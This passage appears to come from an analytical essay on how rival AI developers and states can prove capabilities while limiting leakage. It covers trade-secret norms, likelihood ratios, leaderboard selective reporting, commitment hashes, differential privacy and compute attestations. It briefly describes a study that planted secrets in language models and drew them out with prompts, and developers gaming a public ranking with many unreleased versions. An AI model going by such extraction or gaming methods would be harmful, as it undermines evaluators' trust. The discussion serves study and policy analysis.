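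Suppose *R* is 6 and Δ*R* is 4, and each of two firms has one piece that the other lacks. If they keep their secrets, each earns 10. If they swap, each has two pieces and earns 12. A firm that takes the other's secret and gives nothing back earns 16 and leaves its partner with 6, so cheating earns more in a single exchange but less than swapping over many. If Δ*R* were 8, each firm would earn 14 by keeping its secret and 12 by swapping, so neither would have a reason to trade.

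Most of the know-how was minor, and a competent engineer could have worked it out with enough time and money. It became more valuable when time was short. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they exchanged most information freely, but stopped when a competition for an important government contract was approaching and resumed after the award. If AI developers behave the same way, they will stop trading when they think a decisive advance is near.

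Managers could also misjudge a trade. One firm had found a way to roll a shape that no other minimill could make, and earned an extra $140 a ton from it for several years. By comparison, wire rod, a typical minimill product, cost $284 a ton to make in 1981. The firm lost this advantage when its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at an industry meeting, which infuriated its sales department.

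Von Hippel could not check managers' accounts of their trading, although these were detailed and similar. Some managers said they tried not to share information with direct competitors but recognised that it might reach them anyway. In pilot interviews, trading seemed common among aerospace firms and makers of waferboard, a product similar to plywood, but rare or absent among powdered-metal fabricators. Quanex said secrecy was normal among specialty steel makers, which it regarded as its real competitors.

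### How chefs restrain each other

A recipient that has given something in return can still do harm by copying a secret or passing it on. French chefs have little legal protection against this. They can rarely patent a recipe, copyright does not cover the ingredients or the method, and they hardly ever go to court over trade secrets. Yet they often answer each other's questions. In a survey by Fauchart and von Hippel, in *Norms-Based Intellectual Property Systems*, about 90 per cent of the chefs had received a request for recipe information from a colleague in the past year.

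Fauchart and von Hippel first interviewed ten accomplished chefs working near Paris. All ten recognised three unwritten rules. A chef must not copy a colleague's recipe exactly, must not pass on a secret without permission, and must credit the inventor. Colleagues gossip about chefs who break the rules, think less of them, and stop answering their questions. One chef said of a copyist that "we won't communicate information to him in the future".

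The researchers then sent questionnaires to 485 chefs listed in the Michelin guide and received 94 usable replies. They asked each chef about the last request he had granted and the last he had refused. Chefs were more likely to refuse colleagues whom they expected to break the rules. This link was strongest for the rule against exact copying and weakest for the rule against passing on secrets, which matters most to someone who discloses in confidence.

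Many chefs also considered what they would get in return. Of 68 who answered about a request they had refused, 23 expected the colleague to be less willing to help them in future. Of 68 who answered about a request they had granted, 22 expected the colleague to be more willing. Most of the rest expected no change, often because the two already traded regularly.

The survey shows how chefs decide whom to trust, but not whether the people they trusted kept the secret, because it covered only those who gave information. A chef who refused a colleague might also have judged him more harshly afterwards to justify the refusal.

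The rules can work quickly, as a case from 2006 shows. A contributor to eGullet, an online forum for chefs and food enthusiasts, noticed that dishes on a Melbourne restaurant's website looked identical to those of well-known American restaurants, and posted links to the photographs. Most people who replied condemned the Melbourne chef, and the discussion ended within five days. Newspapers reported the story, and he sent letters of apology to two of the American chefs.

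### What rival laboratories and states lack

The forum could judge that case because anyone could compare the plates. An AI laboratory that borrows a competitor's training method can keep the evidence on its own computers. Its next model may be better, but outsiders will struggle to tell whether the laboratory used the competitor's method or found a similar one itself. A state that learned something useful about a rival's weapons or codes would have even more reason to hide how it used that knowledge.

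Chefs and steelmakers also have many possible partners. The 2005 Michelin guide listed 501 starred restaurants in France, and about forty companies ran minimills in the United States. A cheat who loses his reputation in such a community loses access to many useful colleagues. Fauchart and von Hippel cite research suggesting that a norm is stable only if people whom the cheat did not harm also punish him. When two states deal only with each other, no third party can punish a cheat. A few leading laboratories would have nearly the same problem, since each may gain if one competitor cheats another.

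Social punishment works only on people who care about it. Fashion designers have little legal protection for their designs, and mass-market retailers copy them quickly. The retailers presumably don't see themselves as members of the designers' community, so its disapproval has little effect on them. A foreign laboratory or intelligence agency may likewise care little about the disapproval of American AI researchers.

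The stakes matter most. A steelmaker that gave away too much lost some profit on one product and could expect later favours to recover part of it. An AI developer might give away the method behind its lead, and later favours probably wouldn't make up for that. In that case, in von Hippel's terms, Δ*R* is much larger than *R*.

Even so, rival laboratories may find it worthwhile to exchange less valuable information. Their engineers could compare notes on a tedious technical fault, as the steelmakers did. They could also share warnings about hazards. Von Hippel gives the example of chemical companies sharing information about the dangers of dioxin, where spreading the knowledge can benefit the whole industry. Such exchanges would do little to convince a rival that a laboratory has a particular capability, but they would give each side some experience of how the other handles confidential information.

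### Why the leader has less reason to trade

The party with the most to reveal usually gains least from an exchange, because it gives away more in the hope of getting a single improvement back. In the conversation between two firms, suppose that one is two ideas ahead and that explaining its latest idea also reveals the earlier one. With 30 per cent of customers contested, it earns $19 per customer by staying silent and about $18.50 by starting a conversation. If it is ten ideas ahead, it earns $65 by staying silent and $48 by talking.

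The leader could instead start with its oldest idea and reveal the others gradually. But the follower's first replies would probably be improvements the leader had already made, so the leader would learn little until the follower had nearly caught up.

Quanex gave this kind of reason for not trading, saying it had nothing to learn from the other minimills, though some managers at those minimills disagreed. A leader can underestimate what its competitors know, particularly if it has stopped talking to them. A laboratory may also lead in one area and lag in another, and it could then trade information about the first for information about the second. Von Hippel's basic case requires only that each side has something the other lacks.

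A follower would gain the most from a trade but has the least to offer, and it can't be sure how far behind it is. The leader's refusal to trade may confirm that there is a gap, which is a form of progress leakage. But refusing is a poor way for a leader to prove its lead, because a laboratory with nothing worth trading might also refuse, to hide how little it has.

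## How each demonstration adds to belief

A rival can weigh any evidence for a claim, such as a public demonstration or a refusal to trade secrets, by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A demonstration that a bluffer could give just as easily has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the rival's belief.

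The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A 20 per cent chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4, and the rule for updating is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The consultant who sold her proof in stages started with odds of 1 to 4 that she was genuine. A genuine consultant would always pass her free test, and an impostor would pass one time in four, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of 4 and raised the odds to even.

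Suppose a rival gives a developer's claim a 5 per cent chance of being true, and each demonstration has a likelihood ratio of 5, meaning that it multiplies the odds by 5. Four demonstrations raise the probability to 21, 57, 87 and then 97 per cent. The second and third add the most, and a fifth would add only about two points. A discloser that gives up after one demonstration because the rival still has doubts may therefore be stopping too early. Continuing after the fourth reveals more information but barely raises the rival's belief.

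### Demonstrations that overlap

A rival can multiply the ratios this way only if the demonstrations are independent, meaning that a bluffer who had managed the earlier ones would be no more likely to manage the next one.

Suppose a developer claims to have a model that can solve hard problems in many fields, and a rival suspects that the developer may only have a narrow tool. If the claim is false, there is a 10 per cent chance that the developer has a tool that solves every problem of one kind. Without that tool, the developer would still solve one in ten of those problems, by luck or with human help. A model as good as the developer claims would solve them all.

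The first solved problem raises the rival's confidence from 5 to 22 per cent. A second problem of the same kind raises it to 33 per cent and a third to 34 per cent. Further problems of that kind cannot raise it past 35 per cent, because the narrow tool would solve them all too. Three independent problems would have raised it to 88 per cent. The developer would do better to solve a different kind of problem.

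In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at attacking software that the company did not plan to release it generally. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the model attacked known flaws in part of the Firefox web browser. It produced 181 working attacks, while the company's previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts. This is strong evidence that the new model was better at that task. But all 181 attacks were on one program, without some of the browser's usual defences, so the hundredth success added very little to the evidence from the first ten.

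In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie pointed out that language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as major browsers. Success there doesn't show how well Mythos would do on medical devices or industrial control systems. They also noted that a security company, Aisle, had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. If weaker models can produce the same results, those results are poor evidence of a large lead.

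### Letting the rival choose the test

Suppose a truthful developer's model can solve 60 problems on a list of 100 hard ones, and a bluffer's can solve five. If each developer chooses which problem to demonstrate, both will succeed, so the demonstration won't help the rival tell them apart.

If the rival picks a problem at random, the truthful developer has a 60 per cent chance of solving it and the bluffer 5 per cent. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 12 and would raise the rival's confidence from 5 to 39 per cent. But the truthful developer has a 40 per cent chance of failing, and a failure would lower the rival's confidence to about 2 per cent. The developer can reduce this risk by asking for ten problems instead of one, since a model that solves 60 per cent of problems will rarely do as badly over ten as one that solves 5 per cent.

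The rival may not want to set a test, because its choice would reveal what it worries about. A challenge that someone else has already published is a useful substitute. In July 2026 Anthropic announced an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK's designers had provided a weakened version for people to attack, and Anthropic's code broke it within hours. The designers had no wish to help Anthropic. But Anthropic chose which result to announce, and outsiders could not tell how many other schemes its model had failed to break.

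### The best of many attempts

Selective reporting is the main weakness of demonstrations as evidence. The discloser decides what to show, so the rival sees the successes and has to guess at the failures.

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models, shows how much selective publication can matter. Visitors enter a request and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, and the site uses the votes to score each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had tested several unreleased versions of a model on the site and could publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes in the same ranking.

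Every score depends partly on luck. To measure this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between the two. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so the difference was unremarkable. But a developer can benefit from luck alone if it can hide the lower score.

Those margins allow a rough estimate of how much luck raises the best score in 27 attempts. If they are the usual 95 per cent margins, luck typically moves a score by about 11 points. The best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high on average.

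Repeated attempts can greatly reduce the likelihood ratio of a published score. An excellent model might reach a certain score half the time and a mediocre one only one time in twenty. If the developer made one attempt, that score has a likelihood ratio of 10. With 27 attempts, a developer of mediocre models has a 75 per cent chance of reaching it at least once, while a developer of excellent models is almost certain to, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.3.

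The size of the advantage on the real site is in dispute. Singh and colleagues report conflicting gains from their simulations, about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. Arena, as the site is now known, replied that the researchers had chosen the amount of random variation arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as people voted on the released model. It also argued that a developer choosing among different versions is partly finding a better model, which is a real improvement.

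Fresh votes are a good remedy because the developer cannot select them. Under a policy LMArena published in May 2025, if a developer has tested more than ten versions in parallel, the site labels the score "provisional" until the released model has received 2,000 new votes. This works only if the ranked model is the one people can use. The Decoder reported that Meta had admitted entering a version of Llama 4 optimised for the ranking. The ordinary version scored much lower when Meta submitted it.

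A rival laboratory or state usually can't get fresh evidence like this. It has to guess how many attempts the developer made to get a result, and a suspicious rival will assume there were many. An honest developer that succeeded on its only attempt will then get little credit.

A developer can make a demonstration more credible by reporting all its attempts, not only the successes. Carlini and colleagues did this for a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The successful run cost less than $50, but they explained that it was one of a thousand runs, which cost nearly $20,000 in total and also found several dozen other flaws. Schneier and Lie still called the announcement a "highlight reel", because Anthropic had not said how often its model reported flaws that did not exist.

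Hidden failures matter more when a developer claims that its model finds flaws reliably than when it claims that the model has found a particular flaw everyone else missed. The rival needs to know the failure rate to judge the first claim, but one real flaw is enough for the second, however many attempts it took.

### Hard to find, easy to check

The most convincing results are hard for a bluffer to find and easy for a rival to check. Some also reveal little about how the discloser obtained them.

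The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) notes that it came without a paper. Alpöge published only the code, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

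Computers could check the 17 million lines, which nobody could read in a day. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reported that one checking program accepted the full proof in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads. Another program, written by different people, took 28 minutes on 80 threads. Sutherland posted the files so that anyone with a large enough computer could repeat the checks.

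Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that AI-written proofs need more than one kind of check because the code might prove a slightly different statement from the one people care about, or exploit a bug in the checker. Lean's creator, de Moura, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are very effective at finding such bugs. Lean therefore now includes several additional checkers, one of which comes with a proof of its own reliability.

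Volunteers confirmed that the code proved the standard statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, and they ran several independent checkers. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the day after its release.

The proof has an enormous likelihood ratio as evidence that the theorem is true, and a smaller one as evidence of Claude's ability, since people might have done most of the work. But mathematicians had been trying to prove the theorem for 167 years, so Anthropic's staff probably couldn't have done so without a very capable model. A proof of an easier theorem would be much weaker evidence of Claude's ability, even if the proof were equally certain.

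Like the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, this proof reveals very little about how the company trained its model. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it while they were still waiting for an explanation of its new ideas, so a rival could be sure that the proof was correct before anyone outside Anthropic understood it.

Codebreaking results are harder to judge from outside. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the attack on HAWK and one on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. But the HAWK attack runs on a computer, and the cryptographer Matthew Green, on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), called such attacks "extremely easy" to verify, since the discloser can send the code to anyone who wants to try it.

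The AES attack would take about 2⁸⁹ operations, so nobody can run it. Mythos found it in a week, but two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct. A rival would need the full method to check the attack and would have to do much of the same work, so publishing a result like this reveals the whole method but convinces the rival only slowly.

Even when an attack runs, the discloser does not have to send the code. The rival could create a new key, encrypt some messages with it, and ask the discloser to recover the key. A bluffer would have almost no chance of guessing it. Anthropic checked its own attack on another weakened cipher in much the same way, by choosing keys at random and confirming that the attack recovered them. The discloser would reveal that an attack exists and roughly how fast it is, but not how it works. Zero-knowledge proofs go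 further by convincing a checker that a statement is true while revealing nothing else.

### Commit now, reveal later

Some evidence is too dangerous to release immediately. A report of a software flaw, for example, helps attackers until someone fixes the flaw. A discloser can publish a *commitment hash*, a short fingerprint of the report, and release the report later. Changing even one character of the report produces a completely different hash. Nobody can work out a detailed report from its hash, and it is practically impossible to write two reports with the same hash.

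When Carlini and colleagues described Mythos in April, more than 99 per cent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. They discussed some of these flaws in outline and published fifteen hashes of the reports and attack programs. They promised to release each document within 135 days of telling those responsible for the software. They also acknowledged that the hashes proved nothing about the files' contents, which "could be empty".

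Anthropic now publishes a much larger ledger of hashes. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that each hash covers a document giving the software project, the type of flaw, its location and severity, and the steps to reproduce it. The document also includes a separate hash of the program that demonstrates the flaw.

Anthropic reveals each finding in stages. Until it has told the software's maintainers, its public ledger shows only a hash and a date. Once it has sent them the report, the ledger also shows how severe the flaw is and when Claude discovered it. Anthropic names the project and the type of flaw only after the time allowed for a fix has run out. At that point it normally publishes the original document too, so anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the one in the ledger.

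Anthropic gave these totals for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Some findings skip a stage. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers, without an outside review.

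The firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, which partly answers Schneier and Lie's complaint about false alarms. But they had reviewed only about a sixth of the total, and Anthropic prioritises the most serious findings, so the rest may contain more mistakes. The 629 patches, though slow to arrive, are better evidence for a sceptical rival, because maintainers have little reason to change their software to make Anthropic look good.

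In the November update, Anthropic also reduced three of its totals, mainly because many of the reported findings turned out to be duplicates.

A hash adds almost nothing to belief until the discloser releases the document behind it, because a bluffer can publish the hash of an empty file. After the release, a matching hash proves that someone had that exact text by the time the hash appeared. It does not prove that the text is correct, which readers have to establish by testing the flaw or checking the argument. It also does not show whether a person or a model found the flaw.

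The date also needs independent support. The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or first listed it. A rival should rely only on the date when someone outside the company first saw the hash or saved a copy.

Hashes alone do not prevent selective reporting. Someone could write 64 predictions covering every possible combination of winners in six tennis matches, publish a hash of each, and later reveal only the correct one. Readers can guard against this if they can see the full list of hashes and count how many the discloser never opens. Anthropic's ledger had 7,349 entries in November, and Anthropic states in its rules that it never removes a hash. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the entry stays on the list, but readers never see what it contained.

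A rival may be able to work out a short or predictable text from its hash. If it suspects that a hidden sentence names one of a dozen ciphers, it can hash the likely sentences and look for a match. The discloser can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before hashing it.

The joint statement of 5 December gave outsiders no hash to check later and no demonstration to test. Anthropic and OpenAI did offer some evidence by saying they would move their own systems to the new encryption standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. A bluffing company would be less willing to pay for that move, although the NSA's advice gave both companies a reason to make it anyway.

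The companies could also have published a hash of their technical findings without naming an algorithm. This would have done almost nothing to convince a foreign government in December 2026, but after the move to the new standards, they could have released the findings and let that government check that they had told the truth.

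## How leakage adds up over repeated disclosures

A rival keeps what it learned from earlier disclosures, so a discloser has to consider what each new one adds to the total. Information theory measures leakage in *bits*, and each bit halves the number of possibilities the rival has left. Suppose a training method consists of ten yes-or-no choices, and the rival starts out thinking that all 1,024 combinations are equally likely. Revealing three of the choices would leak three of the method's ten bits and leave 128 combinations.

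*Composition* is the way leakage from several disclosures combines into a total. It follows the chain rule:

total leakage = leakage from the first disclosure + what the second adds to the first + what the third adds to the first two, and so on

The total leakage is the same whatever the order of the disclosures, so a developer that will eventually release everything cannot reduce it by reordering them. The order still matters because the developer may stop partway and because the rival has longer to use whatever it learns first.

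How much a disclosure leaks depends on what information the rival already has. A developer that reviews each release separately can therefore overestimate or underestimate the total leakage.

### Pieces that overlap and pieces that combine

Suppose a job advertisement reveals the first four of the ten choices, and a conference talk reveals the third through sixth. Each leaks four bits, but together they leak only six because both reveal the third and fourth choices. Repeating an old disclosure in new words leaks little more, for much the same reason that a third solved problem of the same kind adds little to belief.

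Some disclosures leak more together than they do separately. Suppose a developer tosses a coin and publishes 0 for heads or 1 for tails. Later it publishes a second digit, which matches the first if the secret answer to some yes-or-no question is no and differs if the answer is yes. Each digit alone is random and leaks zero bits about the secret, but anyone who compares the two learns the answer, which is one bit.

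Cryptographers hide messages this way and call the first digit a random pad. Ordinary statistics can have the same effect by accident. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) gives the example of a medical database that contains a Mr X. One query asks how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and another asks how many people not named X have it. Both answers are totals over a large group, but subtracting the second from the first shows whether Mr X has the trait. Similarly, a company that reports the computing power used by its whole research division, and later the total for every project but one, has revealed how much the remaining project used.

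A rival may learn a secret by combining a disclosure with information from someone else. Netflix once released film ratings without the subscribers' names, and researchers identified some of the subscribers by comparing the ratings with reviews on a public film website. A discloser may not know what the rival will combine its releases with, even if it keeps a complete record of them.

Bits also measure information rather than harm. Each digit of a safe's combination carries the same number of bits, but a thief can't feasibly try every remaining combination until only a few digits are unknown.

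### What a refusal gives away

A discloser could try to track everything it has released and refuse any request that would complete a pattern. Dwork and Roth argue that checking every combination of answers can take an impossible amount of computation, and that a refusal can itself reveal the secret. If a laboratory says "no" when it lacks a capability and "no comment" when it has one, then "no comment" means yes. To hide the answer, it would also have to say "no comment" about capabilities it lacks.

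Silence can be just as informative after a long series of routine disclosures. In an example from Dwork and Roth, Mr T buys bread regularly for years and then almost stops. An analyst might conclude that he has developed diabetes, and Mr T may be harmed even if the analyst is wrong. A laboratory that publishes on a subject for years and then goes quiet invites the same kind of guess.

Automated proofs can also leak information when they fail. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system that lets an AI company prove which model answered a customer's request without exposing the model. Earlier systems proved statements about a simplified version of the model's arithmetic. The real model sometimes departs from that version, and then even an honest company can't produce a proof. Whether this happens depends on the hidden calculation, so every success or failure leaks a little information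 about it. Suppose one hidden configuration fails once in 1,000 requests and another never fails. A rival who sends 3,000 requests to the first has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, which rules out the second. Song aims for an honest company to fail at most about once in a million responses.

Staged disclosure can leak information in the same way, because the rival will draw conclusions from where the discloser stops. The discloser can reduce this leakage by fixing the number of steps in advance, but it then has less freedom to react.

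### A budget for privacy loss

Differential privacy is the best-developed system for tracking leakage over many releases. Statisticians use it to publish facts about a population while protecting the privacy of each person in it.

An older survey technique illustrates the idea. To estimate how many people have broken some law, a researcher asks each person to toss a coin in private and answer truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has broken the law says "yes" three times in four and someone who hasn't says it one time in four, so a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 3, which leaves room for denial. The researcher can still estimate the total because the random answers average out over a large group.

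Differential privacy turns this into a general guarantee. Take any two databases that differ by one person's record. A method of publishing results is ε-differentially private if, for every possible set of results:

probability with one database ≤ e^ε × probability with the other

Epsilon (ε) caps the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In the coin-tossing survey, ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. If ε is 0.1, a release can multiply the odds that a person's record is in the database by at most 1.105, enough to raise an attacker's confidence from 50 to 52.5 per cent.

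A small ε for one release doesn't protect anyone over a long series of releases. If the researcher asked one person the same question ten times, with new coin tosses each time, a lawbreaker would say "yes" seven or eight times on average and anyone else two or three times. The simplest composition rule is to add the epsilons, so the total for *k* releases is at most *k* × ε. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares this to dividing a sum of money between the parts of a system. Giving one part a larger share makes its results more accurate but leaves less for the others.

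The simple sum assumes that every release does its worst and that all of them point the same way. In practice, some of the random noise misleads the attacker, so the losses partly cancel. The advanced composition rule takes account of this and gives a total of:

ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ′)) + *k*ε(e^ε − 1)

Here δ′ is a small probability that the loss will exceed the total. The second term covers the average loss, and the first allows for random variation above it. To prove the rule, Dwork and Roth break the total loss into what each release adds given the earlier ones, as the chain rule does. Both rules hold even if the attacker chooses each question after seeing the previous answers.

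Suppose there are 100 releases, each with an ε of 0.1, and δ′ is one in a million. The simple sum is 10, while the advanced rule gives 5.26 + 1.05, or about 6.3. Because these totals are logarithms, a total of 10 would allow an attacker to multiply the odds by about 22,000, and a total of 6.3 by about 550.

| Releases, each with ε = 0.1 | Simple sum | Advanced rule, δ′ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
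| 5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 35 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27 |

With fewer than 35 releases, the simple sum is the tighter bound, because the allowance for bad luck outweighs the saving from cancellation. If each release reveals enough to double the odds, the advanced rule never gives a tighter bound, no matter how many releases there are. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2015), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, derived the exact limit, which improves on the advanced rule. But a developer that plans a handful of substantial disclosures to a rival should not expect cancellation to help much, and should use the simple sum as its worst-case estimate of the total leakage.

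A budget also has to cover releases by people who don't talk to each other. Dwork and Roth imagine a man, Bob, whose details are in 10,000 databases over his lifetime, run by administrators who may not know of one another. To keep Bob's total privacy loss at 1 or less with near certainty, each database can have an ε of only about 1/800. The disclosures of December 2026 came from two companies, several government agencies and the press, and nobody could set a budget for all of them.

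### Why a capability is harder to protect

Differential privacy protects one record among many, which limits its use for hiding a capability, a fact about a whole system. Dwork and Roth illustrate the limit with a study which finds that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premiums may rise as a result, but the study has not breached his privacy, because it would have reached the same conclusion without his data. A developer's capability is more like the study's finding than the smoker's record.

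Differential privacy's guarantee also weakens as the group of records it protects grows. If one record has an ε of 0.1, a group of 50 has an ε of 5. Statisticians want this, because a survey of cancer patients should give different results from a survey of healthy teenagers. But an AI model's ability to break ciphers doesn't come from any small set of records, so the guarantee gives it little protection.

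A developer would not want this protection for the claim itself. In the earlier example, four demonstrations raised a rival's confidence from 5 to 97 per cent by multiplying the odds by 625, which requires an ε of at least 6.4. With an ε of 1, the developer could never raise the rival's confidence above about 13 per cent. The developer needs a high likelihood ratio for the claim and a low one for all other information, but differential privacy cannot separate the claim from that information when both are facts about the same system.

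Adding noise also doesn't work for every disclosure. A developer can blur the figure it reports for its monthly use of computing power, but a proof of a theorem is worthless if it is slightly inaccurate.

The bookkeeping is still useful. A developer can keep one list of everything it has released, set a limit on total leakage before it starts, and assume that the rival will see every item. But the developer will have to estimate the leakage by judgement, so the total won't have a mathematical guarantee.

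### Rebuilding records from totals

In 2003 Dinur and Nissim proved that releasing enough totals and averages, which many organisations treat as safe, can reveal almost every record behind them. In their model, a database holds one secret bit for each person, and an attacker asks how many people in various groups have a 1. The database's owner adds some error to each answer. If the errors are much smaller than the square root of the number of people (well below 100 for 10,000 people), the attacker can recover nearly everyone's bit by searching for a set of records that fits all the answers.

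The attacker has to collect roughly as many answers as there are people in the database before recovering anything. They then recover most of it at once, so an owner watching for gradual harm would get no warning.

The US Census Bureau later tried this on its own publications. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) explains that the bureau had released over 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, in 180 sets of tables. It released individual records for only a 10 per cent sample, and in those it named no area with fewer than 100,000 people. But it published tables for single census blocks, some with one resident, because it thought that combining people's data into totals protected them.

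The researchers used 34 of the 180 sets to rebuild records of each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. With ages grouped into 38 bands, every record was exactly right in 70 per cent of blocks, home to 97 million people. An attacker could confirm this from the published tables alone. The bureau has since adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census.

Critics doubt that this amounts to an attack. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* argues that similar results can come from the ordinary statistical inferences that census data is meant to support. If nearly everyone on a block is of one race, anybody can guess a resident's race and usually be right. Abowd and colleagues answer this well by pointing to the 3.4 million people whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common combination on their block. Guessing that combination would be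 wrong for all of them, but the reconstruction allowed an attacker to infer their race and ethnicity with 95 per cent accuracy.

When measuring leakage, a discloser should count only what the rival learned from the disclosures, not what it could have guessed from general knowledge. A laboratory that blames its own announcements whenever a competitor makes progress will overestimate the leakage.

### The mosaic argument for secrecy

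Intelligence agencies have long assumed that an adversary can assemble harmless facts into a damaging picture. American lawyers call this the mosaic theory, and federal agencies use it to refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act. David Pozen examined its history in 2005. In his abstract, which appears in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, he called the theory "essentially valid" but complained that agencies had applied it in ways nobody could disprove.

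In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts* the same year, Pozen said the argument could extend to "pretty much anything", since any fact might become dangerous when combined with another. The worst example he gave was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*. After the attacks of September 2001, the government closed a whole category of deportation hearings to the public, arguing that details from them might help terrorists. The court accepted this without looking at individual hearings, and said it was in no position to see the mosaic for itself.

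Pozen knew of only one freedom-of-information case that the government had lost after using the theory. In *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, a reporter asked how often the FBI had used search warrants that it didn't have to reveal to their targets right away. The government replied that adversaries could adjust their behaviour if they knew. The court considered how this would work, found the argument too weak, and ordered the release.

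Jaffer (2010) observes in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a description of the world, but that people usually offer it as an argument. An AI developer could use it to justify withholding its failure rates or safety incidents, because no outsider could rule out that they might help a competitor. The developer would then lose credibility by withholding information that might not help a competitor at all.

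It could instead test the claim by specifying the secret, giving a team of outsiders everything it had already published plus the proposed new item, and seeing whether they could work the secret out. The Census Bureau did something similar with its tables.

Extracting a secret in a test proves that it can leak, but failing to extract it is much weaker evidence that it can't. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, planted secrets in language models and recorded the responses to all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set. In 30 cases, at least one prompt drew out the secret. On average, someone who tried 256 prompts at random would have missed every leak in 41 per cent of those cases. A rival with more time than the test team could also find a combination that the team missed.

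### What a series reveals about an AI developer

Arms-control proposals for AI often rely on regular reports about computing power. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let monitors check it. Each report, or *attestation*, might confirm only that a group of chips had complied. But a series of reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of faulty chips could show how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival could compare the reports with satellite images, electricity use, hiring and publications.

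Suppose the reports reveal that a training run began in early March and ended 90 days later. The dates alone reveal little about the model. But if the rival estimates from satellite images and power supplies that the site has 100,000 chips, and each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it can estimate that the run took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The dates and the chip count complement each other as the two random digits do, though less perfectly.

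Some of this leakage is avoidable. Dwork and Roth describe a method for checking a long series of figures against a threshold. The checker adds random noise to the threshold and to each figure, reports only whether the noisy figure is above the noisy threshold, and stops the first time it is. The whole series leaks at most a fixed ε, however many "below" answers come first. A compute monitor could use this to hide any one small experiment, but not a run big enough to cross the threshold, which the monitor is meant to catch. The noise would also cause occasional false alarms.

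Leakage also depends heavily on who receives the reports. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require an international technical body to collect declarations, monitoring data and inspection results and pass them all, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. The evidence would be more convincing because neither government would have to take the body's word, but each would build up a complete archive on the other. Daley instead wants monitors to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, limit how long they keep it, and test what leaks when someone asks repeatedly or combines it with other data. He concedes that nobody has shown this to be possible against a hostile state.

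Developers also publish test scores and release dates to attract customers. Each one reveals little beyond the quality of a single model, but together they reveal a trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* combined the scores of many models into one index and found that the best score had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted several curves to each of four measures and tested how well they predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

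A single score could not have revealed this change. It is progress leakage, but it also hints at method. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. That hint would help a rival decide where to spend its research budget. The timing doesn't prove the cause, however, and the companies had announced their reasoning models anyway, so rivals mainly learned from the scores how much the approach helped.

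Disclosing the outputs themselves can go further, since a rival with enough of them can train a copy of the model.

### Old disclosures and better analysis

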